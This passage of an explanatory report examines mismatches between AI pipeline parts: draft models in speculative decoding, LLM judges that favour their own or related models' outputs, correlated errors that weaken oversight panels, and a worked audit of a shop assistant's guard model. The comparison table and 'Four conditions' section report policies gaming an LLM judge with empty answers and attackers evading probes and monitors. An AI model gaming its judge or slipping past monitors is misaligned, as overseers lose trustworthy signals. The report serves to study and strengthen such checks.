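### New subjects and updated target models

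Acceptance can fall because users raise subjects that were rare in the draft model's training data, which is an ordinary data mismatch. It can also fall because a developer fine-tunes the target model. This is closer to concept shift, because the correct guess changes even for the same text.

In *Training Domain Draft Models for Speculative Decoding*, Hong, Raju and colleagues (2025) kept the same draft model, Llama 3.2 1B, and measured the effect of replacing a general target model with one fine-tuned for the subject of the test questions.

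| Subject | Acceptance with general target | With fine-tuned target |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 60.7% | 37.5% |
| Chinese | 49.6% | 35.7% |
| Coding | 59.4% | 55.2% |
| Mathematics | 78.3% | 75.4% |

With four drafted tokens, the formula gives a drop from 2.3 to 1.6 tokens per round for biology. The drop for mathematics is small, so fine-tuning the target doesn't always require a new draft model.

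*FlexSpec* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop. The draft model, Llama 2 7B, had an acceptance rate of 0.72 with the original Llama 2 70B, 0.45 with a version tuned for mathematics and 0.18 with one tuned for programming. The subject matter of the tests changed along with the target, so these figures combine the effects of both changes. If a draft run takes a tenth as long as a target run, in line with the models' sizes, then at an acceptance rate of 0.18 generation would run at about 87% of the speed of the target alone.

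Generation speed can vary with the subject of the text even when neither model changes. In *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026), one pair of models kept an average of 4.70 drafted tokens per round on programming problems but only 0.67 on multilingual questions, and the speed fell from 168 tokens per second to 46. The draft model may have seen little multilingual text, but code may also be easier to predict. Telling these explanations apart would require testing a second draft model trained on multilingual text.

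Hong and colleagues ran that kind of comparison for function calling, in which a model writes structured requests to other software. Their draft model's acceptance rate was 60.3% before further training and 82.6% after training on 2,000 examples from the same collection as the test. After training on 20,000 examples from a different function-calling collection, the rate was only 72.1%. The target model stayed the same, so at least 22 points of the original disagreement came from what the draft model had not yet learned. The smaller gain from ten times as much data suggests a close match between training data and test matters more than quantity here.

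### Draft models trained on short answers

Draft models can have the same length problem as Gemini's probes. In *Test-Time Speculation*, Kumar, Sanghavi and Das (2026) tested three popular designs, which developers typically train on sequences of fewer than 2,000 tokens. On one set of mathematics problems, the average number of tokens per round fell from 3.7 in the first 10,000 tokens of an answer to 1.5 in the last 10,000. With a design called EAGLE-3, the average was about 1.1 after 20,000 tokens on every task, which gives practically no speedup.

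In a test with Llama 3.1 8B, the target model became more certain as its answers grew longer, so the later text was not inherently harder to predict. The draft model nevertheless did worse as the answers grew, and by 12,000 tokens it gave the target's preferred token a probability of only about 1 in 600.

For comparison, Meng (2026), in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*, used two ordinary small language models as draft models, neither of which had been trained on short samples of the target's output. On 500 mathematics problems, acceptance did not fall over the first 8,000 to 12,000 tokens. After Meng excluded answers that reached the length limit, acceptance was 3 to 7 percentage points higher in the second half of an answer than in the first.

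This is consistent with short training sequences causing the decline, but doesn't prove that they do. Meng's draft models are complete language models, whereas EAGLE-3 is a small network that takes the target model's activations as input, so the design could also matter. A better test would train the same design once on short sequences and once on long ones, as Kramár and colleagues did with their attention probe.

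Meng also found that rejections were most common at words such as "wait" and "however", where a model reconsiders its reasoning. When the system sampled its answers, the acceptance rate at these words was 0.79 for a draft model from the target's own family and 0.44 for one from another family. Both draft models had rates of at least 0.93 on numbers and mathematical operators.

### Retraining a draft model while it works

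Each time the target model checks the draft model's proposed tokens, it produces training data by computing its own probabilities for them. Kumar and colleagues use these probabilities to update the draft model during a single answer, which raised the number of tokens per round by 41% on average.

Since a poor draft model can't damage the output, an operator can deploy an untrained one. Wang, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training*, tried this at Together AI with a simulated stream of requests, grouped by subject. The draft model started with random weights, and none of its tokens were accepted. After about 10,000 requests, it averaged 2.46 accepted tokens, close to the 2.57 of a draft model trained in advance. In other tests, continuing to train an existing draft model made generation 1.25 times as fast as leaving it fixed. Drafting helps less on a busy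 server, which has less spare capacity. For one target model, it made generation 1.51 times as fast with one request at a time and 1.09 times as fast with 16, but slightly slower with 32.

Reinforcement learning is a harder case because the target model is the policy, which changes at every training step. Developers use draft models in this setting because generating responses takes up most of the training time. According to *FastGRPO* (2025), a fixed draft model's acceptance rate declines as the policy changes. Updating the draft model alongside the policy raised the average generation speedup from 1.94 times to 2.78 times.

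Iso and colleagues found that the draft model's original training data mattered more than the policy's changes. The table shows how much the draft models sped up generation when the policy started from a base model.

| Draft model's original training data | Fixed during training | Updated during training |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 1.51 times | 1.63 times |
| Responses to the same mathematics prompts | 1.77 times | 1.78 times |

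Updating helped the chat-trained draft model a little and the well-matched one hardly at all. The draft model in *FastGRPO* was also trained on chats, so some of its larger gain may come from learning mathematics rather than from adapting to changes in the policy.

These experiments also test the guarantee. Iso and colleagues found that the policy's accuracy followed almost the same course with and without drafting. *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also reports little difference in rewards and accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter policy. Its method made the whole training process 1.19 to 1.88 times as fast across models of up to 122 billion parameters.

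### Where the guarantee ends

The guarantee covers only the target model's probabilities, so the system also reproduces the target's mistakes. The match is exact only in theory. *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) describes it as holding "within hardware numerics". A processor may round numbers differently when it checks several tokens at once, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen. The number of tokens per round also depends on the text, so someone who can observe a response's timing may be able to infer something about its content.

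The guarantee no longer holds if the operator loosens the acceptance rule to gain speed. Leviathan and colleagues describe a version called lenience, which multiplies q(x) by a number *l* below 1 before the comparison. With *l* = 0.5, the chance of keeping "voucher" in the shop's example doubles to 0.5. The acceptance rate rises from 0.7 to 0.8, but if the replacement rule stays the same, the final probabilities become 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The customer is twice as likely to be offered a voucher as she would be with the target model alone. Even with lenience, no token can become more than 1/*l* times as likely as the target would make it.

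Any rule that keeps more of the draft model's guesses changes the output's probabilities. *DIVERSED* (2026) presents a theorem that, among the best possible rules, those that reject fewer guesses always depart further from the target model's distribution. In the example, rejections fall by 10 percentage points and exactly 10 points of probability move from "refund" to "voucher".

Another rule, typical acceptance, keeps any drafted token whose probability under the target model is above a threshold. If all three of the shop's tokens passed, the output would follow the draft model's probabilities. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* compares this rule with exact checking on the same pair of models, after excluding tokens below the threshold in both cases.

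| Task | Drafted tokens kept, exact rule | Accuracy, exact rule | Accuracy, typical acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 4.87 | 62.2% | 56.9% |
| Mathematics | 3.93 | 76.1% | 69.8% |
| Tool use | 2.58 | 86.3% | 81.4% |
| Multilingual questions | 0.55 | 36.7% | 27.9% |

Accuracy fell on all four tasks, with the largest drop on the multilingual questions, where the two models disagreed most. Four tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is what one would expect when the draft model's errors can reach the output.

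A third approach trains a small judge to decide which disagreements are harmless. *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* reports that using a judge trained mostly on mathematics was sometimes both faster and more accurate than exact checking. When the researchers reversed the mix, so that nine-tenths of the training data was code, average accuracy fell from 83.1% to 64.5% in mathematics and from 76.7% to 57.9% in programming. The code-heavy data was closer to the programming test, so a mismatch of subject can't explain the fall there. The code examples came from only 880 problems, compared with 7,473 for mathematics, so they may have been too few or too poor to teach the judge which errors matter.

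## What makes a mismatch exploitable, and whether shared data cures it

Some of the nine failures described so far slightly reduce speed or lower accuracy by a point, while others let a policy earn rewards for empty answers. The table compares them.

| Failure | What moved | Form of mismatch | What searches for the gap | Is the failure visible? | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
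| Upgraded depth network | The depth network | Mostly a poorly chosen test; partly different proportions | Nothing | Only in a test of the whole system | Going back to the old network |
| Under-trained tokens | Nothing; the two training texts differed from the start | Coverage gap | Curious users and researchers | Yes, once someone uses the token | The tokens are rare in ordinary text |
| Reward overoptimization | The policy | Change after training | Reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection | No, the score keeps rising | Limits on drift; new human labels |
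| Judge that approves empty answers | The policy | Probably a coverage gap | Reinforcement learning | Not in the reward, but obvious in the responses | Someone reading the responses |
| Guard models and deepfake detectors | Prompts, response models or fakes | New kinds of input | Attackers | Misses are hard to see | Retraining; for guards, the chat model's own refusals |
| Probe on long prompts | Prompt length | Coverage gap, left open to save money | Attackers | Not in an overall score | Better pooling of token scores |
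| Retrievers that favour machine text | The document collection | Change after training | Publishers have a reason to | Only when comparing paired texts | Differences in content; other ranking signals |
| Misleading documents | Nothing; relevance never meant usefulness | Different aims; partly a coverage gap | Nothing by default | Rarely, the wrong answer looks normal | Training the reader with distractors |
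| Draft models | The target model or the subject | Change after training | Nothing | Yes, as lost speed | The acceptance rule |

### Four conditions

The form of mismatch is a poor guide to the danger. Under-trained tokens and the judge's empty answers both involve coverage gaps, but most users never notice the tokens, while the empty answers ruined a training run. A mismatch seems to be exploitable when four things are true:

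- An adversary, a market incentive or a training process can steer inputs into the gap.
- The component gives a wrong result there instead of abstaining.
- Whatever does the steering gains from the wrong result.
- No later check catches it.

No part of the depth network's system gained from a missed pedestrian, so nothing made the difficult scenes more common. Abstaining matters because it lets the operator use a slower, better method. Kramár and colleagues' cascade of a probe and a language model depends on the probe abstaining, so it can't correct a probe that is confidently wrong.

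These four conditions are drawn from nine cases, and another system might not fit them. The judge and the draft models are a useful test because one meets all four conditions and the other does not.

In the training run in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, the policy could easily write an empty phrase, the judge usually approved it, each approval was a reward, and nothing checked the reward before it changed the policy. Other experiments each removed one of these conditions. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, retraining the judge prevented the collapses. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, a policy ignored an error that worked only half the time, because the gain was too small. In *Gaia2*, adding a later check on style ended the agent's exploit. The systems differed, so the comparison is loose, but a single change was enough in each. Keeping a policy from writing the exploit would be harder, since it can write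 any text.

A user can easily raise a subject that a draft model never learned, and the draft model will propose wrong tokens instead of abstaining. The acceptance rule then corrects the errors before they can change the output's probabilities. This alone doesn't prove that the rule provides the protection, because hardly anyone gains from a bad guess anyway. Loosening the rule made the same two models less accurate, which is better evidence.

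### Accidents and exploitation

A bad depth estimate, a distracting document or a slow draft model causes accidental harm roughly as often as difficult inputs come up in ordinary use, and exploitation makes those inputs more frequent.

Researchers have directly observed training processes find such gaps, both with judges and with the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments. No one had to intend it. People have also found gaps deliberately, mostly when invited to look for them. Some of the prompts that Kramár and colleagues' probes missed came from deliberate attempts to evade them, and BitMind pays competitors whose fakes fool its detectors. These tests show that attackers can find gaps, but they don't measure how often criminals do.

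In several other cases, exploitation is inferred from the incentives. Publishers could rewrite their pages by machine to rank higher, but the experiments measured rankings, not publishers' behavior. Someone could plant a misleading document where a retriever will find it, but the distracting passages in the experiments came from ordinary retrieval or from the researchers. Land and Bartolo only warn that under-trained tokens could help people bypass safeguards.

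### When a judge checks its own work

Matching a component's training data to its inputs often helps. Training the attention probe on long prompts fixed most of its misses, and Malik and colleagues got better policies from reward models of the same lineage. But if a checker shares its training data and base model with the model it checks, it may also share that model's blind spots.

Early evidence came from models judging their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then compare their own summaries with those written by people and by the other models. All three tended to choose their own. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well they recognised their own text, self-preference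 changed roughly in proportion. On one of two datasets, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured whichever summary was labelled as theirs, even if the label was false.

But a model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) concludes that this explains much of the self-preference in capable models, but that harmful self-preference remains on tasks the judge got wrong.

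Even that remainder may not be favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer. They measured how likely the judge was to choose its own answer anyway, then replaced that answer with another model's equally unsuccessful one. If *s* is the probability of choosing the worse answer, the self-preference that remains is

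s(own answer, reference) − s(other model's answer, reference)

| Judge and test | Chose its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, CNN news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| GPT-4, XSUM news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |

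Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no self-preference beyond the control on the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used, although some larger models still showed a clear bias on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

The control weakens the case for favouritism, but it doesn't make self-checking safe. The judges in the table chose a worse answer about a third to two-thirds of the time on questions they had answered badly themselves. A model that checks its own work is therefore least reliable where it has made a mistake, whether or not it favours its own text.

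*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a later study of medical questions, still finds a bias. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and the bias towards answers from its own model family was about as large. Revealing who had written each answer changed the bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection.

Similarity also makes a checker less useful. Suppose a system samples answers until a verifier (a model that marks answers right or wrong) accepts one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines the verifier's gain as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all sampled answers that are right. If 60% of answers are right and the verifier accepts 90% of those and 30% of the wrong ones, 82% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points. If it accepts 60% of the wrong ones instead, the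 gain is only 9 points.

Among 37 models, Lu and colleagues found the largest gains when the verifier came from a different family than the model it checked, and the smallest when a model checked itself. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled those it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Other causes may contribute. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, two of the strongest families, already rechecked their work in 96% and 73% of their answers, so a second check had fewer errors left to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) also reports that strong models' wrong answers are more coherent, which makes them harder for any verifier to detect.

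### Preferences that pass through training data

A judge can also be related to a model through the model's training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that judges tend to overrate student models trained on the outputs of models related to the judge.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Gemini then judged the two students against each other. If GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The preference leakage score is the mean of this excess for the two judges.

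| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer was itself trained on the judge's responses | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The preference was almost as strong in a second generation of student models. But it is not universal. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 as the two judges, the score was −0.1% for one student and 1.7% for another.

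The score measures disagreement between judges, so it doesn't show which judge is right. Li and colleagues therefore also used comparisons that people had labelled. GPT-4 wrongly chose a related student's response 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected one. Correcting its verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

Much of the preference seems to come from writing style. When another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' responses, but a small trained classifier told three students apart with 82.4% accuracy. So a developer can't rule out this bias by asking the judge whether it recognises the text.

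### Errors shared across companies

Buying the checker from another company provides less independence than one might expect. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% on another (13% expected by chance). Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies.

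A judge without a reference answer will tend to approve a mistake that it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested nine judges on 39 models. After accounting for the models' accuracy, they found that every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

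Shared errors also limit what a panel of judges can add. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli chose many questions on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible readings, but difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

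A panel of models can do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

More recent models may share more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were about 92% accurate on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. To see what this could mean for a checker, suppose that a model and its checker each get a share *p* of yes-or-no questions wrong. They are both wrong on a share

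p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

If the model and the checker each get *p* = 10% of questions wrong, they will both be wrong on 1% of questions if their errors are independent and on 6% if the correlation ρ is 0.56. At the higher correlation, the checker would miss six times as many of the model's errors.

Some of the correlation may come from wrong labels in the benchmark. If 3% of the labels were wrong, three perfect judges would all appear to err on the same 3% of examples. Random label errors barely changed the correlation among ten weaker judges, but they would make up a much larger share of the apparent errors of judges that are 92% accurate.

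Leading models from different companies had about the same correlation (0.42) as three Gemini models had with each other (0.40). The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, but adding the small models did not always help. On the same benchmark, a panel of 11 leading and small models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a safety dataset where the leading models had little advantage, the mixed panel scored higher, with 71.3% compared with 68.0%. Adding more independent models therefore helps most when they are almost as accurate as the rest of the panel.

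It is still unclear why models share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models built for grading made mistakes in the same places as ordinary language models. It lists shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters as possible reasons, but its data can't distinguish between them.

### Matched inputs and independent errors

A checker's training inputs should cover what it will receive, but its errors should be independent of those of the model it checks. The term "shared data" doesn't distinguish these requirements, because a training example includes both an input and a label. To improve a judge, a developer can collect the policy's current responses, including empty and broken ones, have people label them, and use them to train a judge built on an unrelated base model. The judge then sees the kinds of response it will have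 to assess without learning to rate them as the policy would.

Components that don't check other components only need matched training data. For example, a draft model should resemble its target as closely as possible, since nobody relies on it to disagree with the target.

For checkers, the two aims conflict when the easiest source of coverage is the model itself or a close relative. Master-RM learned from responses that one Qwen model wrote and another labelled. This data covers a Qwen policy's responses well, but it can also teach the judge the labelling model's errors. The problem is worse for a probe because it reads the activations of the model it monitors. If a disguised attack produces activations much like those of a harmless prompt, the probe has little to detect. Kramár and colleagues' cascade used Gemini 2.5 Flash as both the monitored model and the second checker. It still had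 a lower error than either checker alone, so a shared base model doesn't make all errors the same.

The conflict is sharpest for reward models. Malik and colleagues got better results with a reward model from the policy's own lineage, even when the preference data was the same, but such a model may fail to penalise the policy's characteristic mistakes. Goel and colleagues found nearly the opposite in ordinary fine-tuning, where a strong model gained more from a weaker model's labels if the two made different mistakes. The tasks and training methods differ too much to say which result would hold more widely. Malik and colleagues also compared average scores on nine tests, which can rise even if the policy and its reward model come to share more errors. To check for shared errors, a developer could train one policy with each kind of reward model and have people label the responses that each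 reward model scores highest.

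## How to audit a pipeline for mismatched parts

An operator can look for mismatches without access to any supplier's weights or training data. The audit has five steps: listing the connections between parts, checking whether each part's inputs have changed, measuring errors on live inputs, swapping parts one at a time, and deciding which events should trigger another audit. This sequence is not an official standard, but most of the steps have published methods.

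Suppose the clothes shop's assistant has a retriever that the shop set up two years ago, a guard model from a security company, and a reader that the shop rents from an AI lab. The guard checks both customers' messages and the reader's answers. Last month the shop switched to the lab's newly released version of the reader. Since then, more customers have complained that the assistant refuses to answer ordinary questions.

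### List the connections and the assumptions behind them

For *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems* (2021), Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI) interviewed 20 people who develop or deploy machine-learning systems. They collected 140 "mismatches", cases in which someone's wrong assumption about part of a system caused trouble that shared information would have prevented. Their term is broader than data mismatch and includes, for example, a model that needs more memory than the production computers have.

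The 140 cases involved 232 pieces of missing information. About 36% concerned the trained model, most often its specifications or test cases, and only 14% concerned the training data or the data the system processed in use. One software engineer had never managed to get the data scientists to describe the components or provide a reasonable test for them. The figures are a poor guide to how common data mismatch is, because the interviewees were the researchers' own contacts and the study left out problems that sharing information couldn't have solved, such as too little training data.

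Lewis and colleagues propose descriptors, which are forms with fixed fields that a program can read. CMU SEI's public tool, *TEC*, has eight. Four describe the raw data, the code that prepares it, the training data and the production data. The other four describe the trained model, the system's purpose, and the computing environments for development and production.

A program can then compare the fields. Lewis and colleagues suggest a chi-square test, which measures how far a set of counts departs from what one would expect. Suppose the guard's descriptor gives the languages of its training prompts as 90% English, 8% French and 2% German. Of 500 recent messages to the shop, 400 are in English, 50 in French and 50 in German. The training shares would give 450, 40 and 10, so

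χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 5.6 + 2.5 + 160 = 168

If the shares had stayed the same, a value above 6 would occur only about 5% of the time. Nearly all of the excess comes from German, so the shop should test the guard in German. This method works only for recorded properties.

TEC describes one model and its surroundings. The shop needs a set of descriptors for every part, plus a list of the connections.

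| Connection | What the shop knows about the receiving part's training | What that part receives now |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message to guard | Prompts from before 2025, 90% in English | Messages in English, French and German |
| Customer's message to retriever | Web searches and encyclopedia questions | Questions about orders and returns |
| Retrieved documents to reader | Nothing, because the lab keeps this secret | Policy pages, some of them out of date |
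| Reader's answer to guard | Answers from three older models | Answers from the new reader |

Connections that occur only in some conversations are easy to forget. For instance, if the assistant adds its previous answer to the next search, the retriever also receives machine-written text. The connection from the new reader to the guard looks the most likely to be mismatched, since the guard's maker finished training it before the new reader existed.

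### Check whether a part's inputs have changed

The shop can find out whether the new reader's answers differ from the old one's by training a small classifier to tell them apart. This is the classifier two-sample test, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) analyse in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. For the shop, it would go as follows:

1. Take 2,000 past questions, send a random half to each reader, and label every answer "old" or "new".
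2. Shuffle the answers and set half of them aside for testing.
3. Train the classifier on the other half.
4. Measure how often it labels the test answers correctly.
5. Compare this accuracy with what guessing would give.

If the two readers' answers have the same distribution, the accuracy will be close to 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), where *n* is the number of test answers. With 1,000 test answers, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above 52.6% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

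Suppose 20% of the new reader's answers contain long stretches of reasoning, compared with 0.1% of the old reader's, and the answers are otherwise alike. The best possible classifier labels answers with such reasoning "new" and all others "old". It is right about nearly all of the old answers and 20% of the new ones, for an accuracy of 60%.

This figure also indicates the size of the change. According to *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), twice its margin over 50% is a lower bound on the total variation distance, the smallest share of one distribution that would have to change to match the other. Here the bound is 20%, almost exactly the share of answers that changed. A weaker classifier would have given a lower figure. To find out what changed, the shop can read the answers that the classifier most confidently labels "new", as Lopez-Paz and Oquab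 suggest. Most would contain written-out reasoning.

A high accuracy doesn't prove that anything is wrong. If the new reader began every answer with "Hello there!", the classifier would be nearly perfect, but the guard might work as well as before. The test can also miss a rare kind of input. If ε is the classifier's margin over 50%, the chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level is approximately

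Φ( (ε√n − 0.82) / √(¼ − ε²) )

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If only 1% of the new answers contained reasoning, even the best classifier would have a margin of 0.45 points. With 1,000 test answers, the shop would have about a 9% chance of noticing, and it would need more than 100,000 to have a 90% chance. If somebody already suspected written-out reasoning, simply counting it would work much better, because ten cases in 1,000 new answers and one in 1,000 old ones is already a clear difference.

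### When the training data is secret

These comparisons show whether the guard's inputs have changed, but not whether they resemble its training data, which its maker keeps secret. The shop could send the maker a sample of answers without personal details and ask it to run the two-sample test. If the maker refuses, the best reference is a sample from when someone last measured the guard's errors. The test then shows whether that measurement is likely out of date.

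Another option is to monitor the guard's scores. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) recommends testing a model's outputs instead of its inputs, because one number per input is much easier to compare than a whole text. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this on four safety classifiers. The monitor compares the latest scores with a fixed earlier sample, using the statistic

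D = maxₛ |F_now(s) − F_before(s)|

where F(s) is the share of inputs that score *s* or less. The monitor detected 86.8% of the changes, after an average of about 40 inputs when it compared 100 scores at a time.

Leong's changes were easy to detect because they mostly replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones. Mixed traffic like that of a real service raised the false-alarm rate by a factor of 5.4 unless the operator recalibrated the monitor on such traffic. An alarm also doesn't show that the classifier has become less accurate. Missed alarms are more dangerous than false ones. If a guard gives a new kind of harmful answer the same confident "safe" score as ordinary answers, its scores won't change and the monitor won't raise an alarm.

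### Measure errors on each kind of input

To find out whether the guard makes more mistakes, people have to label a sample of answers and compare their labels with the guard's decisions. The sample must include both blocked and allowed answers, because any harmful answers the guard missed will be among those it allowed. The labellers need to know the business and the country. In AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025), a case study from a Singaporean non-profit, testers of a real customer-service chatbot found borderline answers whose acceptability depended on local cultural norms and legal precedents.

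The shop labels 300 ordinary answers and 300 that contain written-out reasoning. The guard is wrong on 6 of the ordinary answers (2%) and 180 of those with reasoning (60%), mostly because it blocks harmless answers. These rates match the earlier example of the shop's output check, so with reasoning in 20% of live answers, the overall error rate is again 13.6%.

Sampling the two kinds separately gives a precise error rate for each, and weighting those rates by each kind's share of live traffic gives the overall rate that customers experience. The shop should also break down errors by language, month and reader version.

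The guard's maker may have reported a much lower error rate because it tested on the same sources it used for training. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect on 18 public datasets of harmless and malicious prompts. Probes trained and tested on prompts from the same datasets reached an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. On six datasets with official test sets, leaving the dataset out of training lowered accuracy by 1 to 25 percentage points. The test prompts came from the same datasets in both cases, so their difficulty can't explain the gap.

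Many of the datasets contained only harmless prompts or only malicious ones, so a probe could do well by recognising the dataset instead of the attack. A separate classifier identified the dataset with 96.6% accuracy. But datasets with both kinds of prompt also showed a substantial gap, so recognising the dataset isn't the whole explanation.

The shop can ask the guard's maker how the guard performed on whole sources, later time periods and response models that the maker kept out of training. If the shop adjusts the guard's threshold itself, it should set the threshold on some kinds of input and test it on others, as Kramár and colleagues did with Gemini's probes.

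### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose the shop also labels 300 random German messages and finds no mistakes by the guard. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This equals 5% when *p* is 0.99%, so the shop can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For *n* trials without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. The limit applies to the average error rate over messages like those in the sample, so a rare kind of German message could still fail every time.

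Much rarer failures take far more trials to detect. A guest article in AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), by a founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI, gives about 10,000 as the number of prompts needed to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. The correct number is about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts would give only a 63% chance of catching it.

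The limit also gives no protection against an adversary, who doesn't choose messages at random. If 1% of messages got through, even an attacker who chose them at random would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts. An attacker who learns from each refusal could need far fewer. Random sampling therefore can't replace a test in which people or programs search for failures.

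### Swap one part at a time

The shop needs to know how much worse the whole assistant has become and whether to go back to the old reader. The guard's error rate doesn't show either, so the shop sends the same 300 harmless questions through four versions of the system in a test environment and counts how many customers would have received a right answer from each.

| Reader | Without the output check | With the output check |
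|---|---|---|
| Old | 240 (80.0%) | 235 (78.3%) |
| New | 252 (84.0%) | 218 (72.7%) |

The new reader is better than the old one by 12 answers without the guard's output check, but worse by 17 with it. The problem therefore comes from combining the new reader with the guard, and neither supplier would have found it by testing its own product.

Testing every version on the same questions makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose the update turned 31 right answers into wrong or blocked ones, and 14 wrong or blocked answers into right ones. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. If the shop had tested the systems on two separate sets of 300 questions, a difference of 17 right answers would not have been statistically significant.

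The simplest repair is to remove the reasoning from each answer before the guard checks it, provided that customers don't see the reasoning either. If the guard then made its usual 2% of mistakes, about 247 correct answers would reach customers. The shop also has to repeat the test with requests that the assistant should refuse, because a repair that lets more answers through may let through harmful ones. The shop could instead ask the guard's maker to retrain it, but would then need to test the whole system again, since retraining can fail to help, as it did with the car detectors.

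To test the retriever, the shop can give the reader the correct document for each question. If the number of right answers rises sharply, poor retrieval is the main problem. Testing every combination of parts soon becomes impractical, because six parts with two versions each make 64 systems. Replacing one part at a time takes only seven runs, including the current system. This can miss failures that can be fixed only by changing two parts together, so the shop should also try replacing directly connected parts in pairs.

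The closest published examples are tests at intermediate points in real systems. In the AI Verify Foundation's pilot, the testing firm Softserve examined a program at Changi General Hospital that extracts facts from medical reports and recommends follow-up care. Besides checking the final output, Softserve compared the extracted facts with a correct version, then ran the extracted facts through a fixed decision tree based on the medical guidelines. This helps show whether a bad recommendation began with a wrong fact or arose later. Unique, whose investment research assistant was in the same pilot, reports in *AI Verify Foundation* that testing showed where retrieval quality determined answer quality.

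### Decide what triggers a repeat

An audit describes the parts that were in place at the time, so the shop should decide in advance which changes require another one.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New reader version | Two-sample test on its answers, errors by kind, swap test |
| New guard version, threshold or instructions | Errors by kind, swap test |
| New tokenizer or tokenizer software | Check for under-trained tokens, swap test |
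| New language, product or set of documents | Two-sample test on the inputs, errors on the new kind |
| Alarm from the guard's scores | Labels for a fresh sample |
| Newly published attack on the guard | Deliberate search for failures |

The shop should also repeat the measurements at fixed intervals, because customers' questions can change gradually without any one event.

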